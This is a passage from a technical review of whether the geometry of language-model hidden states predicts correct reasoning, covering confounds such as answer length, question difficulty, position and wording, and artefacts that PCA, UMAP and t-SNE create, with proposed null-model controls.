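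Question difficulty could also explain why early steps in GSM8K give 0.63 but the first fifth of an answer in MATH500 gives up to 0.88. GSM8K consists of grade-school problems of fairly similar difficulty, while Masoomi and colleagues chose the two extremes of difficulty in MATH500, a harder collection, so difficulty alone should predict correctness much better there. The models, layers and features also differ, so the comparison can't show that difficulty is the cause. A direct test would take questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, generate many answers to each, and compare the paths of right and wrong answers to the same question.

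## The case that length, difficulty and wording explain the differences

Wrong answers differ from right ones in more than the quality of their reasoning. They tend to come from harder questions, they often run longer, and they may differ in topic and wording. These differences affect the hidden states, because the next token depends on what a text is about, how it is phrased and how far along it is. Sceptics accept that hidden states predict correctness, but they think these differences are enough to explain why. On their view, the paths of right and wrong answers would differ even if the reasoning never went wrong.

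### Directness and the length of the path

Length has the clearest effect, since it changes the shape of a path by arithmetic alone. Directness is the straight-line distance between the two ends of a path, divided by the length of the path:

D = ‖h_N − h₀‖ / Σ ‖h_t − h_{t−1}‖

Directness is 1 for a straight path and 0 for a path that returns to its start. Two simple null models give expected values between these extremes.

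- **Random walk.** Every step has length s and a random direction. The squared distance from the start grows by s² per step on average, because steps in unrelated directions neither add up nor cancel. After N steps the distance is about s√N and the path length is sN, so directness is about 1/√N.
- **Scatter around a fixed centre.** Every state is an independent draw from the same cloud. Any two states are then about the same distance d apart, whether they are neighbours or the first and the last. The path length is about dN and the end-to-end distance about d, so directness is about 1/N.

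| Steps | Random walk | Scatter around a centre |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.0006 |

If wrong answers are four times as long as right ones, their directness will be half or a quarter as high, even if nothing else distinguishes them. Anyone who equates low directness with wandering would see wandering in every long answer, including the correct ones. Total path length also depends on answer length, but it increases with every token. Average step size and turning angle have no such built-in dependence, although they can still change as an answer goes on. Layer-axis paths avoid the problem because they have the same number of steps for every answer.

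Length and correctness are closely linked in practice, sometimes because of the experiment's design. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. With a limit of 224 new tokens, 60.6% of its answers to grade-school maths problems counted as correct. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that stated a readable result were correct. Many of the answers originally counted as failures were solutions that the token limit had cut off.

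### What remains after length correction

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, made the most thorough attempt to separate length from the shape of the path. They used 500 competitive programming problems, 500 problems from the MATH collection, and 500 satisfiability puzzles, which ask whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They compared six models trained for reasoning with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families (Qwen, Llama and Phi). Two of the six reasoning models share a baseline. Each model attempted every problem five times, and the researchers recorded the hidden state at every tenth token in five layers, leaving out the final answer.

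Gjølbye and colleagues estimated difficulty by fitting a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, to the results of 32 models. It assumes that model j solves problem i with probability σ(θ_j − b_i), where θ_j is the model's ability, b_i is the problem's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability. The estimated difficulties correlate moderately with Codeforces ratings (0.55), MATH levels (0.42) and the number of conditions in the logic puzzles (0.56).

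The length correction then has four steps, which they carried out separately for each model and layer:

1. Average the directness and the length N over the five attempts at each problem.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts directness from log N across all problems in a domain.
3. Subtract the prediction. The remainder is how much more direct a path is than usual for its length.
4. Compute the rank correlation between this remainder and difficulty.

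Before correction, harder programming problems had much less direct paths in the reasoning models, with a median correlation of −0.73. After correction the sign reversed:

| Median correlation of corrected directness with difficulty | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

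The apparent wandering on hard programming problems came from the length of the answers, and the paths were unusually direct for their length. Gjølbye and colleagues describe a reversal in all three domains, but in mathematics the corrected correlation is close to zero, so the effect mostly disappears there. In satisfiability, the baselines show the reversal as strongly as the reasoning models do.

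They also measured the number of principal components needed to capture 90% of a path's variance, which is close to the effective dimension that Masoomi and colleagues use. In the reasoning models, correcting for length reduced the median correlation between this number and difficulty from +0.65 to +0.18 on programming problems and from +0.58 to 0.00 on satisfiability problems. Much of the increase in dimension on harder problems may therefore just reflect longer answers.

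#### How to correct, and what the result means

The result for directness depends on the form of the correction. Gjølbye and colleagues tried three alternatives and compared the corrected correlations with those from the original method. Replacing log N with N^(−1/2) gave almost the same ranking (agreement of +0.96). Predicting the logarithm of directness gave an unrelated ranking (−0.003), and comparing only problems with answers of similar length gave a largely opposite one (−0.62). They report that the gap between reasoning models and baselines on programming problems remains under all four methods, although its size varies.

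Part of the reversal could come from fitting a straight line to a curve. Suppose three random walks of 100, 400 and 1,600 steps have a directness of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025. The best straight line in log N predicts 0.096, 0.058 and 0.021, so after correction the shortest and longest paths look more direct than expected and the middle one looks less direct. If hard problems have the longest answers, some of them will seem unusually direct only because of the correction. The N^(−1/2) correction fits a random walk exactly, and its agreement with the log N results counts against this explanation. But it would leave a similar curve if directness fell faster with length, as it does for scattered states. Predicting the logarithm of directness handles both cases, and it is one of the two methods that disagree. The check for leftover length effects could miss this curve because it tests for a steady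 trend.

Gjølbye and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for correct and incorrect answers. On programming problems, the reasoning models' median correlation was +0.40 among correct answers and +0.10 among incorrect ones. The correlation therefore doesn't depend on mixing correct and incorrect answers, though it is weak among the incorrect ones.

They also tested a possible cause, the "difficulty direction" that a linear probe uses to read difficulty from the hidden states. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they erased such directions until a probe could hardly read difficulty. On programming problems this took three rounds, and the corrected correlation went from 0.4829 to 0.4828. That isn't very surprising, since deleting three directions out of 3,584 barely changes any distance. In a stronger test, they pushed the hidden states along the difficulty direction at nine strengths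 while the model was reasoning. The correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 with no trend, and pushing along random directions gave 0.26 to 0.43, also with no trend.

All of these correlations concern difficulty, and none compares right answers with wrong ones. Gjølbye and colleagues write that their corrected statistics are "not a direct measure of reasoning quality". Their labels for the text support this. In four of the six reasoning models, the link between difficulty and directness on programming problems came with more changes of strategy and more expressions of doubt, which is the opposite of what we would expect if hesitation made the path wander.

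Length can't explain all of the differences, because Sun and colleagues' classifier still worked after they balanced the lengths of right and wrong answers. But balancing length doesn't control for difficulty. When one model attempted each programming problem 30 times, about 80% of the variance in directness was between problems and about 20% was between attempts at the same problem.

### How far difficulty alone can go

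Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the argument about difficulty in a simple formula. It separates the pairs of answers to the same question from the pairs that mix two questions:

AUROC = λ × AUROC(same question) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(different questions)

where λ is the share of pairs from the same question. A score that depends only on the question gets exactly 0.5 on the first part, but it can do very well on the second. With one answer per question, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, λ is zero.

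Bulut tested how well a score based only on problem difficulty can perform, using 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems. Each answer's score was the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem, usually just one. The score uses neither the answer's text nor its hidden states, yet its AUROC was 0.873. It was 0.917 on a set of graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each by a Llama model. A real monitor wouldn't have the other attempts, but hidden states can provide a good estimate of difficulty. Masoomi and colleagues could distinguish their easiest problems from their hardest with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95 using only the first fifth of the hidden-state path.

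Many wrong answers may have no point at which the reasoning failed. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took wrong answers by two Qwen3 models to hard maths problems and restarted the model from many points along each answer. For more than half of the answers, at most about a tenth of the restarts from any point, including the bare question, reached the correct answer. A monitor that flags these answers might be useful, but it is detecting that the problem is too hard for the model rather than that the reasoning became unstable.

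### Right and wrong attempts at the same question

The cleanest control compares right and wrong attempts at the same question, so that difficulty, topic and prompt are identical. Bulut did this with 128 MATH problems and 256 answers to each from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A probe on the hidden states of the first four tokens reached an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, close to the 0.84 David reported in 2025 for a similar setup. When Bulut applied the same probe within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers, the AUROC fell to 0.496, and it was no better than chance at any of ten points up to token 512.

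The score across problems also fell, to about 0.55 by token 32. Bulut attributes this to the first few hidden states still carrying information about the question, which fades as the model writes. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports a consistent pattern, in which predictions of correctness first get worse over the course of an answer and then improve towards the end.

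A probe trained across problems might miss a signal that exists only within them, so Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on the result. It was at chance at token 4 and reached 0.556 at token 32, with a 95% interval of 0.522 to 0.588. Separate probes for each problem found a strong early signal in three of the 22 problems. In two of these, the wrong answers were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the right ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. In the third, the lengths matched, so the early text must have differed. These three problems contain only 84 of the 2,178 wrong answers.

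Bulut's result is strong evidence against very early predictions of failure, but it covers only the first 512 tokens of answers that can be many thousands of tokens long. It also comes from one model, whose hidden states Bulut recomputed with a compressed copy. A smaller experiment added fifteen early signals, including hidden-state geometry, to a baseline that used only the question. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but with 33 test cases the interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.17.

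Kirin found a clearer signal when comparing answers to the same question. The test used synthetic logic puzzles and only the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a result. The probe ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs. The table compares this with the other tests by Kirin and Bulut, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Test | Across questions (AUROC) | Same question (AUROC) |
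|---|---|---|
| Bulut, maths, token 4 | 0.85 | 0.50 (0.47–0.53) |
| Bulut, maths, token 32 | 0.56 | 0.53 (0.49–0.56) |
| Kirin, logic puzzles, first 48 tokens | 0.68 | 0.74 (0.64–0.83) |
| Kirin, logic puzzles, another version of the model, first 32 tokens | 0.65 | 0.57 (0.46–0.67) |
| Kirin, grade-school maths, first 96 tokens | 0.63 | 0.53 (0.45–0.61) |

Kirin's probe seems to have succeeded by detecting answers in which the model will settle on a result too soon. In a larger set of 237 pairs from the same puzzles, the result usually appeared earlier in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe was correct in 76% of the pairs where this happened and in 52% of the others. Settling too soon is arguably a real failure of reasoning, so it would be unfair to call it a confound, but nothing about it suggests instability. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens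 did just as well, with 75% of the 73 pairs correct.

A practical version of the same test is to generate several answers to one problem and use the probe to pick one. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), this did no better than picking at random and clearly worse than taking the most common answer.

### Position in the answer

Sun and colleagues showed that a probe can detect how far along an answer is, so position matters whenever the compared states come from different points. Subhnil and colleagues tried to find the step at which a recoverable answer becomes unrecoverable. This step tends to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. A rule that always guesses the same relative position is therefore a strong baseline for locating it.

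In ten training runs on the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step never beat this rule. Averaging five probes beat it, but only under one of two training settings. Subhnil and colleagues also measured how far each step's hidden state lay from those of correct answers to the same problem, a version of "departure from a reference path". This distance had an AUROC near 0.5 for finding the step at every layer, on 76 answers. They think that noise in their labels, which are based on 4 to 16 restarts per point, may hide a real signal.

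One control is to compare a step only with others at a similar position. With this control, a probe for final correctness still gave lower scores at the decisive step in the larger model, but no difference was detected in the smaller one.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position by shuffling the success and failure labels among the states at each position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can do well only by recognising the position. Probes trained on the real labels beat these control probes by an average AUROC of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so position explains only part of their performance. However, the shuffling mixes labels across questions, so the real probes may still benefit from differences in question difficulty.

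### Topic, format and wording

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show that a UMAP plot can easily mislead. They gave Qwen3-14B 750 questions from three datasets, used to represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. They took the hidden states from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. UMAP still showed three clean clusters, and a probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

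Removing the effects of dataset, number of answer options and response length by regression lowered accuracy to about 33.5%, which is chance. Some of this drop was inevitable. Each type of reasoning came from exactly one dataset, so removing the effect of dataset also removes any signal of reasoning type. The experiment shows that neither the clusters nor the perfect score is evidence that the model represents types of reasoning, though it can't rule out that the model does.

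In the same data, a difference in format could be mistaken for a difference in correctness. The model got 73.2% of the deductive questions right and more than 90% of the others, so 67 of its 105 wrong answers came from the deductive dataset. In a plot coloured by correctness, most of the wrong answers would therefore fall in one cluster. Predicting errors from the dataset alone would give an AUROC of 0.69.

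Topic can also explain the differences. If a test combines easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends, "correct" and "old" are nearly the same label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) addresses this by adding obscure older facts that the model gets wrong. It also compares every probe with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as the year, subject, length and keywords.

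The answer's wording is another possible explanation, and often a strong one. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models wrote conclusions that two other language models judged. Ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict marking, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so the failures were visible in the text. The original keyword-based labels had made the hidden states look better. Such labels partly measure wording, which hidden states also encode.

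In Subhnil and colleagues' experiment, a probe trained on hidden states performed slightly better than eleven features of the text. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while the text features reached 0.78 and 0.77. The difference is statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the minimum they had set in advance for saying that a probe uses information in the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved the prediction, so the hidden states contain something that these features miss.

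### Answers already in the text

Any probe that reads the hidden states just before the answer marker, as Sun and colleagues' classifier does, may only be checking an answer already in the text. Kirin found that 56% of 1,557 answers to logic puzzles stated the correct conclusion before the marker. In an earlier test on grade-school maths, Kirin had tried to hide the answer by cutting the text where the correct number first appeared, but this made the cut depend on whether the answer was correct.

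The control uses only measurements taken before any answer appears. In Kirin's first such test, the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.758, while the model's confidence in its tokens reached only 0.515. On a second set of puzzles, the baseline also used facts about each question, including its difficulty and which option was correct. This baseline reached 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the interval for this gain just includes zero.

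Hidden states measured just before the final answer may reflect the answer itself and not only the reasoning behind it. *Right Makes Might* (2026) compares the last-layer hidden states of ten generated solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems. Right before the box that holds the final answer, pairs of correct solutions were more similar than other pairs. This could be because successful reasoning converges, or because correct solutions to the same problem are about to produce the same number. By the first position inside the box, the states in all pairs were nearly identical.

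### Repeated samples and the choice of layer

Generating several answers per question can also lead to a probe being tested on questions it saw in training. Kirin reports that this inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model. Masoomi and colleagues and Subhnil and colleagues prevent this by splitting their data by question, and *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) does the same for repeated generations from one prompt.

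Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also inflates them. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the AUROC of a useless score has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the 33 layers of a small Llama model were independent, the best would reach about 0.62 on average by chance. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero.

In its follow-up experiments on diffusion language models, which refine a text in several passes, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compares only attempts at the same problem and keeps those attempts together when splitting the data. This controls for differences between problems, but not for the choice of layer, because the paper reports the highest score over all layers and picks that layer using the same scores.

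Masoomi and colleagues avoid this by fixing the layer in advance, and Gjølbye and colleagues by reporting the median over five layers. Bulut shuffled the labels to see how high the best of the 22 separate problem probes would score by chance, and the winners reached AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.76. With the real labels, the best probe reached 0.92 at token 4, so it passes this test, but a result of 0.75 selected the same way would not.

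## Shapes that PCA and UMAP produce on their own

A projection can also create a pattern that is not in the data. PCA turns a random walk into a smooth arc, and UMAP can break one continuous sheet into separate islands. An arc or island in a plot of hidden states may still be real, but it is weak evidence until someone has run the same procedure on data that lack the effect to see whether the shape still appears.

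### PCA of a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA produces from a random walk, which has no goal or stages. They wanted to understand plots of how a network's weights change during training, but the mathematics covers any path in many dimensions. Suppose a walk takes n steps of length 1 in random directions, in a space with far more than n dimensions.

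1. Write the positions as the rows of a table, one row per step, and subtract the average position from each row.
2. PCA normally uses the covariance matrix, which has one row per dimension. Use the n × n matrix of dot products between positions instead. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and each of its eigenvectors gives the course of one component over time.
3. Fill in that matrix. In a space of many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the dot product of two different steps is close to zero. Before centring, the positions after s and t steps therefore have a dot product close to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. Chance has now dropped out, and every such walk gives nearly the same matrix.
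4. Find the eigenvectors. Apart from one corner, the inverse of the uncentred matrix has 2s on the diagonal and −1s beside them, so multiplying a sequence by it compares each value with its two neighbours. For the cosine cos(πkt/n), this comparison gives the same cosine again, multiplied by 2(1 − cos(πk/n)). For a long walk, the eigenvectors are these cosines, and centring does not change them.
5. Invert the multiplier to get the k-th eigenvalue of the walk, 1 / [2(1 − cos(πk/n))]. As n grows, this approaches n²/(π²k²).
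6. Divide by the total. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the eigenvalues add up to n²/6, and component k holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

| Component | Share of variance | Course over time | Shape when plotted against component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | Moves from one extreme to the other | |
| 2 | 15% | Turns once, halfway through | Parabola |
| 3 | 7% | Turns after one third and two thirds | S-shaped curve |
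| 4 | 4% | Turns after each quarter | W |

The first two components hold about 76% of a random walk's variance, although the paper's text gives roughly 80%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the formulas by simulating 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The curves usually differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted line. The formulas apply to steps from any distribution with a mean of zero, as long as the steps spread over far more dimensions than the walk has steps. With 1,000 steps in only 1,000 dimensions and uneven noise, the curves were rougher but kept their shape.

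On a plot of the first two components, the walk starts in one corner, crosses to the far side, turns back exactly halfway and ends in the corner next to the one where it started. It also seems to slow down at both ends, because the cosines are flat there and the points bunch together, even though every step has the same length. Someone who expected a model to start carefully, change its approach and settle on an answer could read all three stages into this plot.

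### How closely hidden states resemble a random walk

The curve stays largely the same under several departures from a pure random walk. If the walk has a steady drift, the first component follows the drift and the others behave as before. If each step partly continues the previous one, the cosines stay the same and the leading components explain slightly more of the variance.

A strong enough pull back towards a centre removes the curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein model this pull by shrinking the position by a fraction α before each step. The path moves like a random walk for roughly 1/(2α) steps and then stays at about the same distance from the centre. In 1,000-step simulations, the curves were almost identical to those of a random walk at α = 0.0001, visibly different at 0.001 and unrecognisable at 0.1.

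Token-by-token hidden states are probably closer to the strong-pull case, because the state can jump with every word and neighbouring words may have little in common. The effective dimensions that Masoomi and colleagues measured are consistent with this. A random walk needs about 12 components to reach 95% of its variance, while their largest model's answers needed more than ten times as many on average.

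But a high effective dimension doesn't rule out an arc in the plot. Suppose that 10% of the variance in a 500-token answer comes from a slow random drift, and the other 90% from scatter that changes with every token and spreads evenly over many directions. It would take more than 450 components to capture 95% of the variance. The scatter contributes only about 0.2% of the variance to each component, while the drift contributes 6% to the first and 1.5% to the second. A plot of the first two components would therefore show the arc with slight scatter around it, even though those components hold only 8% of the variance.

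Averaging makes the arc more prominent. Replacing each block of 25 tokens in this example with its mean cancels most of the scatter but keeps the drift, which raises the first two components' share of the variance from 8% to nearly 60%. Studies that average the tokens within a reasoning step, as Alvarez and Baheri do, therefore come closer to the conditions of the theorem than studies that keep every token. How close depends on how fast the hidden states drift. A researcher can estimate this by subtracting an answer's average state and computing the correlation between each state and the next, which is roughly 1 − α. A single correlation can mislead because the pull may be weaker in some directions than in others, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that the slow directions come to dominate the plot.

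Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so a hidden state's path across layers behaves like a random walk if the updates point in unrelated directions. The path also has far fewer points than dimensions. Later updates tend to be larger, so the projected curve would be a distorted version of the one produced by a random walk with steps of equal size.

PCA plots can also resemble those of a random walk while a network is learning. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also tracked the 25 million weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier, during training. Over 1,500 steps from the middle of training, the PCA plots were almost the same as a random walk's, apart from extra variance along the first component. The network was still learning, and it ended with 71% accuracy on validation images.

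### Phantom oscillations

Random walks are one case of a wider problem. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a paper by Shinn from the same year on "phantom oscillations". Shinn found that PCA can produce oscillating components even when nothing in the data oscillates. This can happen with signals that change smoothly over time or space, and with copies of one brief signal that start at different times.

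PCA tends to produce waves from smooth data because it selects the components that reproduce as much of the data as possible, and a few slow waves can reproduce most of a smooth signal. Dyer and Kording point out that the same thing happens with images, where brightness also changes gradually. Very different datasets can therefore have similar leading components. A moving average makes any sequence smooth, including pure noise, so smoothing a token-level path before applying PCA may introduce the oscillation.

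An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the arithmetic for shifted signals. Suppose that every coordinate i follows the same bell-shaped curve z(t), scaled by a_i and shifted by a small time τ_i:

y_i(t) = a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

Without the shifts, the data lie on a single line and PCA finds one component. The shifts add a second component that follows z′, the rate of change of z. This component is positive while z rises and negative while it falls, so a plot of the two components traces a loop. The shifts in the paper's example arise because researchers recorded different neurons in different sessions. Researchers record all of a transformer's coordinates at once, so any lags between them are real. Even so, the loop would come from one event that reaches some coordinates slightly later than others, not from a detour followed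 by a return.

A turning point in a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence of a change unless something else changes at the same time. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues apply this rule to their own results in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). They trained small transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt, recorded the models' outputs at 2,203 points during training, and ran PCA on the paths of all the models together.

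Some of the paths turned partway through training. Carroll and colleagues interpret the turn as a switch from a general method to one specialised in the training problems. They warn that such turns can arise without any meaningful signal, but they trust this one because the error on unfamiliar problems was lowest at the same point. A turn in the path of a single answer needs the same kind of support, such as a visible change of method in the text.

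The plots also depended on which checkpoints Carroll and colleagues included. Evenly spaced checkpoints gave rather different curves from checkpoints concentrated early in training. Researchers who study hidden states make a similar choice when they keep every token, every tenth token or one state per sentence.

### What the leading components of a transformer carry

In real transformers, the leading components often reflect the architecture and a token's position more than what the model is computing. Ning and colleagues ran a GPT-2 model and Llama 7B on passages from old books, with no questions to answer, and their plots still contain spirals, tails and clusters. (They call the first model GPT-2 Large, but they number its blocks 0 to 11, which fits the smallest GPT-2.)

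#### Position

Ning and colleagues isolated the effect of position by averaging the hidden states at each position over all passages and the middle layers. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its input, and its averages form a spiral in every pair of the first six principal components. Llama handles position only inside attention, yet its early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later ones. Ning and colleagues cannot tell whether Llama's position encoding causes this pattern or attention outputs become more alike as the preceding text gets longer. Because the averaging removes the content of the passages, these plots show that position affects the hidden states, but not how much of the variance it explains in a single answer.

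Wrong answers are often longer than correct ones. When they are, they supply most of the late positions, so a plot coloured by correctness would show them concentrated wherever those positions fall.

#### The first token and outlier dimensions

Ning and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary in first position, and with Llama the vast majority produced the unusually large norm (vector length) that can hide the structure of the other states. The large norm therefore comes mostly from the position rather than the token. It grows after the first few layers and shrinks again near the end. They cite a 2024 paper on "massive activations" in which Mingjie Sun and others describe these large values as serving partly as a bias term, a constant that the model adds to its calculations.

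One such state can dominate PCA. Suppose 499 hidden states lie about one unit from their average and the first token's lies 50 units away. The first token then accounts for about 83% of the variance. The first component points from the other states to this one, and the plot shows one distant point and a tight cluster. Studies that record only the generated answer avoid this because the first token belongs to the prompt, but those that include the whole text have to drop the first token or rescale the states.

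An outlier dimension, a coordinate that varies much more than the rest, has a similar effect. If one of 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation 50 times that of the others, it holds 38% of the total variance, and the first component is practically that coordinate. Researchers can check for this by listing each component's largest weights. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation removes the imbalance but also amplifies coordinates that hardly vary.

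#### Layers, attention and MLPs

Pooling states from different layers also has a large effect on the projection, because the average norm rises through the layers and jumps in the last block. Ning and colleagues had to rescale every state to unit length to keep the later layers from swamping all other variation. After rescaling, their PCA plot shows a clear progression from layer to layer.

They also recorded the outputs of the attention and MLP components before the model adds them to the residual stream. In the middle layers of both models, attention outputs and MLP outputs occupy separate regions in both PCA and UMAP plots. Plotting the two together would therefore produce clusters unrelated to correctness.

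### Gaps, cluster sizes and distances in UMAP and t-SNE

The most detailed tests of UMAP and t-SNE cited here come from biology. Biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, so their data have about as many dimensions as hidden states, and they routinely plot the cells in two dimensions. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared such plots with the original data. The counts below are converted from the paper's score for neighbour overlap between the two.

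| What a reader might infer from the plot | What Chari and Pachter found |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring dots are neighbours in the data | On average, fewer than 14 of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours were still among its 30 nearest on the page |
| Clusters that lie close together are similar | When they ranked cell types by distance, the ranking on the page had a correlation of 0.4 or less with the original one |
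| Dots in a tight group are more alike than scattered dots | Groups of cells that were all close to each other looked the same as groups that were all far apart |
| Two conditions differ if their dots separate | UMAP separated two conditions that were well mixed in the data, and after a different rescaling it mixed conditions that were separate |

The last row is especially relevant to plots of right and wrong answers, because the plot was wrong in both directions. Some distortion is unavoidable. Chari and Pachter cite a general bound under which preserving all distances among 10,000 points to within 20% takes 1,842 dimensions. This is a worst case, and data with a simple structure may need far fewer, but these plots use only two.

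Cluster size is also unreliable because both methods adjust to local density. They allow neighbours to be much further apart in sparse regions than in dense ones, so a loose group and a compact group can end up the same size in the plot. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) lists lost density differences, false trajectories and exaggerated gaps between clusters among the known shortcomings of both methods.

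#### Settings and starting layouts

The number of neighbours can change what a reader concludes from a plot. When Chari and Pachter plotted embryo cells grown inside or outside the uterus, some groups of cells seemed to exist in only one of the two conditions. Changing the number of neighbours from 5 to 50 made some of these groups disappear. In plots of cell development, the arrows showing its direction differed between 17 and 50 neighbours. Chari and Pachter also tested a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, whose true shape they knew. UMAP never recovered the flat sheet, and at some settings it split the sheet into separate pieces.

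UMAP's seed and starting layout mainly affect how clusters are arranged relative to each other. When two clusters share few links, those links only weakly constrain their relative position, so much of the starting arrangement can survive. With random starts, two clusters may be neighbours in one run and far apart in the next. Starting from a PCA plot makes runs more consistent, but the arc that PCA produces from a drifting path can then carry over into the final plot.

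If hidden states drift slowly over the course of an answer, the nearest neighbours of each state are mostly the states just before and after it. UMAP links these neighbours, so each answer tends to form its own strand or island. All the tokens in an answer share one label, right or wrong, so each island has a single colour. A plot of 50,000 tokens from 100 answers can therefore look cleanly separated by correctness even if the labels are random.

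#### The elephant and the reply

To show how little a plot's overall shape means, Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant. This layout preserved distances within and between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They recommend working in the original space where possible and treating two-dimensional plots as illustrations.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that these measures were too limited. They accept that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances, but when they measure how well the plots keep neighbourhoods and classes together, they find that the plots do carry biological information.

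Both sides can be partly right. If UMAP replaces all 30 of a cell's neighbours with other cells of the same type, it fails the neighbour test completely but still keeps the types together. Chari and Pachter also have some evidence about types, since a cell's 50 nearest neighbours predicted its label less accurately in two dimensions than in more. A two-dimensional plot could still be useful despite that loss of accuracy.

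The dispute matters for only some claims about hidden states. The defence by Lause and colleagues could apply to the claim that right and wrong answers form separate groups, because that claim is about neighbourhoods. Step size, directness and sharp turns all depend on distances, which neither side expects a t-SNE or UMAP plot to preserve. Ning and colleagues make a similar distinction, using UMAP for clusters and PCA to study the geometry of position.

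### Null models for hidden-state plots

A useful null model keeps as much of the real data as possible and removes only the effect being tested. The researcher then applies the same projection, settings and colours to the real data and the null data.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk with matched steps | Number of steps and the length of each | Any preferred direction or planned turn |
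| Walk with a pull to the centre | The above, plus the correlation between successive states | Stages and turning points that reflect the reasoning |
| Hidden states in random order | Every point and every PCA axis | The order of the path |
| Shuffled correctness labels | The whole picture except its colours | Any link between the path and correctness |

A researcher can easily make a matched random walk for a layer-axis path by keeping the length of each move and randomising its direction, ideally so that the moves favour the same dimensions as the real ones. Another option is to shuffle the order of the real moves, which preserves the start, end, path length and directness exactly. Token-level paths need the version with a pull to the centre, because their moves partly cancel each other and a random walk without the pull would stray much further than the real states do.

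Shuffling the order of the hidden states is a simpler control, but it tests very little. PCA ignores order, so the points stay where they are and only the lines between them change. A smooth path and a random walk will both look different after shuffling, so the comparison cannot distinguish reasoning stages from random drift.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a difference between right and wrong answers could be due to chance. The researcher picks a measure of separation, such as the distance between the average right path and the average wrong path, and recomputes it after each of, say, 999 shuffles. Each answer's tokens have to keep a shared label, because shuffling token by token would break up the single-coloured islands and make almost any real plot look significant. If each question has several attempts, labels should be shuffled only among attempts at the same question, so that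 question difficulty cannot produce the difference.

For UMAP and t-SNE, researchers can also repeat the projection with different seeds, starting layouts and neighbour counts. Choosing these settings in advance and showing every result prevents them from selecting only the most convincing plot. A grouping that appears in every plot is more credible, but it may still reflect topic, length or individual answers, so the other checks are still needed.

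Finally, researchers can fit the axes on one set of questions and plot another. This matters most for supervised projections like that of Jiang and colleagues. If 100 answers are labelled right and 100 wrong at random, and their hidden states vary equally in 400 independent directions, an axis drawn through the two group averages will separate those answers with an AUROC of about 0.98. On new answers, its AUROC will be about 0.5, which is chance level. Label shuffling can also reveal this overfitting, but only if researchers refit the axes after every shuffle.

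Separate questions work less well as a control for UMAP. Chari and Pachter used a UMAP layout fitted to cells to place uniformly distributed random points, and the points took on a structure like that of the cells. New answers could likewise fall into the old clusters even if they don't belong there, so the comparison also needs random points placed with the same fitted layout.

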